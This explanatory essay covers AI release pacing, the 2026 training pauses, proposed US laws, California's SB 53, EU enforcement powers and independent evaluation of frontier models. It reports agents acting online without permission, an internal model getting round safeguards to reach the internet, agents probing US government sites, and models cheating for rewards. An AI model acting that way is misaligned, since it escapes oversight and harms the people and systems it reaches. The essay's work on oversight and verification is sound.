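
OpenAI used a form of staged release for Astra. It first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. *Path to Astra* gives the order of access but doesn't specify a failure rate at which OpenAI would widen or narrow access.

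### Automatic stops and error budgets

An automatic stop works while the system is running. The refund company could build one into its payment tool, using its rule of pausing after three confirmed unauthorised payments in an hour. The weakness is that a person still has to check the alerts to confirm that the payments were unauthorised.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes alerts for likely breaches of a critical security boundary during training and testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a change from June 2026, when staff looked into an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

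By November, some stops no longer needed a person to order them. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and training halts automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be asked to review a paused action before it continues, but when another company's software calls the model directly, the task ends.

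An error budget works more slowly. Engineers who run large websites accept that some requests will fail and agree on a limit. Developers may release new features until failures exceed that limit, and then releases stop until the service is reliable again. In an example policy from Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), if a service exceeds its budget in a four-week period, the team halts every change except urgent and security fixes, and the chief technology officer settles disagreements.

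The refund company already has a budget of 9 unauthorised payments a month, because it promised fewer than 10. With a monthly budget, chance would cause many of the halts. An agent that averages 7 a month would still reach 10 in about one month out of six. If the company counts over three months and allows 29, the same agent would exceed the budget only about 4% of the time. The company would react more slowly with the longer count, so it still needs the automatic stop for sudden faults.

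Halting releases also doesn't make the version already in use any safer. The exemption for fixes can become a loophole, since a new model usually fixes something. The company should exempt only changes that address the failures that used up the budget.

A website can have a monthly budget for failed requests, but an AI developer should not have a budget for catastrophes. It could instead set one for earlier steps that might lead to a catastrophe, such as the number of times an agent leaves its permitted environment. The developer would also have to reward staff for finding such cases, so that they keep looking.

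### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. Some delays affected reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's last delay affected pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text.

| Start | Company | What it delayed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and, later, Astra's abilities |
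| By 1 September | Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning | Agents in tests had acted on the internet without permission |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | An internal model had got round safeguards and reached the internet |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, until at least January | A higher standard of security and alignment |

Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that Anthropic had said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the halt as temporary. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to a Chinese news report on OpenAI's September pause.

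That September pause began hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It is easier for a company to say it is confident than to produce a test result. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eight weeks later, and outsiders cannot tell from its release dates how much the pauses slowed the company down.

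Anthropic's November delay is the only one of the four that did not follow an incident. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in releases. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that is about pretraining. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The words "at least" allow Anthropic to extend the delay, but the delay lets evidence decide only if Anthropic would extend it when the security or alignment work falls short.

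In all four cases, the company chose when to stop and when to start again. The delays show that leading developers can tolerate a pause of weeks, but not that a developer would pause for a year if the evidence called for it.

### Proposals to set the pace

Amodei wants rules that cover every leading developer. Amodei's first essay, published in September, proposed evaluators working inside companies, joint control of the pace of AI by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) develops these proposals into principles for a US law, including risk assessments, mandatory testing and speed limits. Under these principles, the government could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security"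 (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The aim is to help prevent AI from building ever better versions of itself without human guidance. At OpenAI's recent rate of about one new version every ten weeks, such a wait would lengthen the cycle to twelve weeks at most, and probably less, because researchers could keep using the older model. Its main value is giving staff two weeks to discover a problem before the new model is used to develop its successors.

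On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Downes is close to right if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if somebody independent judges them.

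Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress with perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. It depends on the probability p that the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If a model gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers can calculate it with little compute and early in training, before a model can do much.

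Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text. The argument is sound, even though Anthropic competes with OpenAI. A limit on any single measure would encourage developers to seek capabilities it doesn't measure. Models also learn to cheat for rewards during reinforcement learning. Perplexity might still help as an early signal that a model needs fuller testing.

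### Bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three US proposals that would let the government block dangerous AI models. All three would also create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and leave stronger state laws in force. None had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
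| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow; makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models |

The two arrangements differ mainly when the evidence is unclear. An unconvincing safety case keeps a model off the market if the developer needs approval, but if the government can only block releases, the model comes out unless officials act in time. SecureBio had four days to deliver preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, so a regulator with only the power to block would need to work fast. Under an approval rule, an understaffed office could delay safe models for months.

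Timing is a problem for the SAFE AI Act. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, and at its recent rate OpenAI would release seven or eight more versions in that time.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want binding rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open*, says that developers should meet safety bars even if this slows the growth of capabilities. In September, however, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", after he had agreed with China's president to share information on AI dangers.

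### The case for releasing sooner

Delaying a safer version also causes harm. Suppose a new refund agent would cut unauthorised payments from 10 a month to 5. Three more months of testing would allow 15 payments that the new agent would have prevented. But if the new version were bad and made 100 unauthorised payments a month, ten times the limit, releasing it to everyone and taking a month to notice would lead to 90 extra payments. On those figures, waiting is better only if the chance of a bad version is above 1 in 7.

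A staged release does better than either choice. If the company gives the new version to 10% of customers for the first month and then to everyone, a good version still avoids 10.5 of the 15 payments, and a bad one adds only 9. This advantage depends on the harm being small and easy to stop. If one failure could start an epidemic, it would not justify trying a model on even a few people.

Restrictions on a released model also have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits the limits will prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. Defenders who can't use the best tool may fail to fix a vulnerability that an attacker later finds with another model. OpenAI's solution is to give vetted defenders more access than the public, which makes sense as long as the vetting is finished before attackers find the vulnerabilities.

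A second argument is that use produces safety evidence. OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company came to favour releasing a series of gradually better systems, learning from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The evidence in earlier sections partly supports this. Nobody had a test for GPT-4o's sycophancy until users encountered it, and calculator hacking was far more common in real use than simulation had predicted.

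But a developer learns from failures only if it notices them, can undo them and still has time to act. OpenAI took eight weeks to connect its agents' behaviour with an attack on another company, and this happened during testing, not a release. When failures are frequent, a developer learns nearly as much from 10,000 tasks as from a million. When they are rare and severe, the harm may outweigh the value of what it learns. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it expects that it may sometimes have to limit a model to trusted users or controlled settings. Learning from deployment is therefore a much stronger reason to release a model in stages than to release it to everyone at once.

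A company that delays a release may lose ground to rivals that do not wait. Amodei thinks a full pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. By Amodei's estimate, US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A US law would remove the fear of losing to another US company, but not the fear of losing to a Chinese one. However, a company gains nothing from being first if it loses control of its own model. The argument about rivals also gets stronger as the delay gets longer, and it does not show that a company with a six-month lead has to skip two weeks of testing.

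The best-supported objection is that early rules may set the wrong tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had already seen some of the material, so it built a new version of the test from more recent flaws. A law that named ExploitBench would already have been out of date. OpenAI also changed its own categories in 2025, when it stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework and split its model autonomy category into several parts.

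Lehane replies that no first step will be perfect and that waiting too long is now the greater risk. A better reply is that Congress could decide who approves a release, which harms count and who bears the burden of proof, and let a regulator replace the tests as newer models make them obsolete. Companies need the same flexibility, but they shouldn't be able to use it on a model that is about to fail. If the refund company wants to raise its limit from 1 unauthorised payment per 100,000 tasks to 2, the change should apply only to versions it has not yet tested.

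## Having outsiders check the evidence

The refund company's own staff count its unauthorised payments, and that count determines whether it may release a new version. Suppose they find 12 doubtful payments in a month of 1 million tasks. They decide that the refund rules allowed 4 of them and report the other 8, so the company keeps its promise of fewer than 10. An outsider who judged 2 of those 4 to be unauthorised would count 10, which breaks the promise. Even honest staff are likely to settle doubtful cases in the company's favour, because it holds the records, wrote the definition of "authorised" and gains from a low count.

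*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts for the state's governor, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It warned that "Transparency alone is insufficient" (quoted in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025) and gave the example of tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. Honest companies can benefit from outside checks too, as when the investigators of the Hugging Face attack corrected OpenAI's account of its agents' goals.

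### Forms of outside check

| Form | What outsiders can examine | Independence | Speed | What readers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing | The released system and public data | High, since nobody needs the developer's permission | Days to weeks, usually after release | Whatever the testers decide to publish |
| Contracted evaluation | An unreleased version, for a fixed time | The developer chooses the testers and the terms | Days to weeks, before release | A report or summary, often after the developer's review |
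| Evaluators inside the company | Internal models, records and staff | They depend on the developer's invitation | Fast, if they are already there when a problem appears | Findings, minus what the developer removes |
| Audit | Records and practices, compared with a stated standard | Higher if somebody else chooses the auditor | Weeks to months | An opinion on whether the claims hold |
| Government inspection | Whatever the law lets officials demand | Independent of the developer, but not of politics | Often months | Sometimes nothing until a formal decision |

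Public testers can compare models, as Gray Swan does, or replay old public chats, but they can't see a developer's internal agents. A contracted evaluator can test a model before release, but on the developer's terms. For example, METR evaluated GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

Evaluators inside a company can notice problems while the model is still in development. Jake Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, compares this with chip-making. A factory that measures its wafers after each step, instead of testing only the finished ones, can find which step went wrong in time to act. Taylor helped start the US government's AI safety work in 2023 and now thinks its evaluators should have worked inside and alongside the AI companies, though they lacked the money and access to do so.

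An audit requires a standard to check against, and much of what people call AI auditing has none. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement from METR that it had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude and that its early work on them consisted of informal pilots. The refund company does have a standard, because its claim gives a number and a definition. An auditor with access to the company's records could reread the 1,000 or so alerts that staff dismissed as false last month, which is about a month's work for one person. To support the same claim, an auditor without access would have to pose as a customer and make about 300,000 requests, none of which led to an unauthorised payment.

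For a company with a claim this precise, an audit is probably the best value. Frontier model developers have a greater need for evaluators working inside the company, because several of their worst incidents happened during testing, before there was a finished product to examine.

### Producing evidence or verifying claims

Cotra, one of the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argued in September 2026 that people were talking about verification too early. Lasting protection against losing control of AI will probably require technical standards that apply to every developer. To write them, people need to know how large the risk is now, what each company does about it and how well that works. The companies' public claims don't provide this information, because most are too vague to prove or disprove and no company's claims cover all the important questions.

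Cotra therefore wants outsiders to work like scientists. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence inside the companies and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could judge the conclusions for themselves. Cotra expects three benefits:

- Companies could learn from each other's methods in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to arrange in private between competitors.
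- Scientists elsewhere could join the debate about standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else, but have much less to gain from fast progress than the companies' employees.
- Readers could tell a searching evaluator from a friendly one.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, is a guide to carrying out California's SB 53. According to the guide, lawmakers risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own ways of managing risk, since they have most of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check what the companies say.

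Both sides think the evidence is too thin for detailed rules and that producing more of it is urgent. They disagree about how useful companies' current claims are. SB 53 gives Cotra's position some support. It forbids developers to make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but if a developer says only that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, an official would struggle to show that this is false. Developers also send the state their assessments of risks from internal use confidentially, so the public cannot see some of the most useful evidence.

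Cotra's argument is much weaker for narrower claims, which can be verified without a mature science of losing control. An outsider can check today whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework, or what share of its agents' traffic goes through a monitor. Outside researchers have already produced usable estimates of that share at OpenAI.

Each approach could also provide something the other lacks. Investigators like those Cotra describes have no right to enter a company. METR and Redwood Research entered OpenAI by invitation and could study only the dates it set. A law could guarantee investigators access after a serious incident. Regulators need measures worth requiring, and Singer and colleagues accept that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. If investigators found a reliable way to count how often agents exceed their permissions, a regulator could make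 every developer report the count and auditors could verify it.

### What California requires

SB 53 puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires them to provide three main things besides incident reports:

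- They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It covers their capability thresholds, safeguards, security, use of outside assessors and internal use of models. They must review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.
- With each new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators took part.
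- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The law requires companies to keep commitments that they write themselves. A company doesn't have to use outside evaluators, but it must say if it uses none. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, according to Lawfare. ARI, an advocacy group, fears that the state will act only on fairly egregious cases if verification isn't required. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

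SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. It bars developers from silencing or punishing employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. The list does not include journalists or private evaluators. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel. An engineer on another team gets less protection.

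### What the European Union can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had much stronger powers over providers of general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as three escalating steps:

1. The Commission can demand documents and information, such as technical documentation and reports on a model. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.
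2. If the information isn't enough, or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, its AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including source code.
3. The Commission can require the provider to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

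Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. A provider can also offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding, which could get a problem fixed sooner than years of litigation would. A recall would do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The first test of these powers concerns the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. In October, the AI Office sent both companies requests for information because it judged the documents they had disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, as saying that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their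 models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal investigation, finding or fine.

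Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Most of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exclusion applies, European inspectors will have the least power at the stage where these incidents happened. California's law covers internal use, but the state receives only the developer's own summary.

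### Practical obstacles

A right to inspect is of little use without people qualified to use it. Christoph describes the EU unit responsible for the riskiest models as small, and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. A report he cites recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The same few experts also move between the companies, the state and the groups that advise it. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives companies' safety reports, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge, but they also give evaluators a reason not to offend a future employer.

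Outside testers also have little time. In its first four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio found a variant that rarely refused certain dangerous requests, but a test that short can't rule out rare faults. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would test models for up to 30 days before release. That would allow more time, but Jake Taylor objects that the leading developers would fund the body and choose which models to submit.

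Evaluators already depend on the companies they assess. Wijk and colleagues took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. They also acknowledge that METR relies on good relations with developers, and that while drafting and editing they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, though they stand by their conclusions. Their candour is to their credit, but candour doesn't remove the pressure on evaluators. Independent funding would help. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A regulator could go further by charging every developer a fee and assigning the evaluators itself, so that no company could reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

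California has taken a first step in that direction. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that a second law, SB 813, requires the state to certify independent organisations that can test frontier models, with a deadline of 1 January 2028. Certification could exclude evaluators who are incompetent or too close to a developer. But Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, argues that laws like this go out of date almost immediately and notes doubts about whether anyone can afford such oversight. The cost objection is weak for the largest developers. The Hugging Face investigation was unusually complex, and $400,000 is still a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The speed objection is stronger, since at its recent pace OpenAI could release five or six more versions before the first deadline.

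Trade secrets limit what evaluators can publish, even when they have seen a lot. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the evaluators paraphrased some of the others. When Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, each company could decide which non-public evidence about itself the report included.

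Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. Details of a safeguard can help an attacker, and evaluators can be attacked too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it makes them publish, but they must describe and justify the cuts as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. METR goes further by having the evaluator state whether the missing material affected the conclusions. This is a good rule for any evaluation, because a developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether its own cuts are important.

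Some people also object to publishing the tests, because attackers and developers could learn to beat them. Jake Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting US government systems are public and that people trust them for that reason. The comparison is imperfect, since a published algorithm still relies on a secret key. An evaluator can similarly publish the method and last year's questions while keeping this year's questions secret.

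### Staff who fear speaking

Outside evaluators also need employees who will tell them where to look. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper that urged developers to keep models' written reasoning useful for monitoring.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company did not say publicly what information it meant.

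The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak reports being told that the dismissal was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, and says that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the three researchers' open letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI monitorable and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also says that what people said about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

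Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what rules applied. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee might break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator something useful. Whichever account is right, the dispute can discourage other staff from talking to evaluators, since few of them will know exactly what the rules allowed. SB 53 would not reassure them much, because it protects reports to certain officials and managers but not conversations with METR.

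A company can reduce this fear by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, what staff may tell the evaluators. The refund company could let any clerk show its auditor any refund record and promise not to punish a clerk who does. An AI developer has more secrets to protect, so its agreement might name the restricted subjects and let the evaluators appeal to the board when a manager refuses a request. The evaluators should also be able to speak to staff without a manager in the room.

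### Reading a safety report

Suppose the refund company publishes this sentence: "Last month our agent made only 0.8 unauthorised payments per 100,000 tasks, as independent experts have confirmed." A reader should check several things before believing it.

"Our agent" should mean the version customers use, with the same tools and safeguards. SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra depended heavily on which variant it tested. The report should also define an unauthorised payment, and say whether the definition has changed since the last report and who decided the doubtful cases.

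The rate should be calculated from two counts, in this case 8 payments and 1 million tasks. Eight payments in a month are compatible with an underlying rate of anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.6 per 100,000 tasks, so they don't establish that the agent is within its limit. Three months with 24 payments would narrow the range to between 0.5 and 1.2, which still includes rates above the limit.

The reader also needs to know how many failures the company could have missed. If its monitor examines every task but catches only 60% of staged failures, 8 detected payments suggest about 13 in all. If a figure comes from tests before release, the reader needs to know how closely the tests resembled real use and whether the model recognised them as tests.

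A figure for "last month" doesn't show what happened in the other months. An agent that averages 10 unauthorised payments a month will make 8 or fewer in about a third of all months. A company that can choose the best of three months will therefore have a figure that low to publish about 70% of the time. A trustworthy report covers every period and every test the company ran, and compares the new version with the old one on the same measure. It also states what result would have stopped the release, because otherwise the reader can't tell whether the evidence could have changed the decision.

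A claim that "independent experts have confirmed" a result needs the most checking. The report should say who chose the experts, who paid them, what they could examine and for how long, and whether the company could change what they wrote. Experts who only read a draft have confirmed much less than experts who counted the payments again from the original records. The experts should also publish their own account, including what they could not check, because otherwise the reader must rely on the company's description of what they confirmed.
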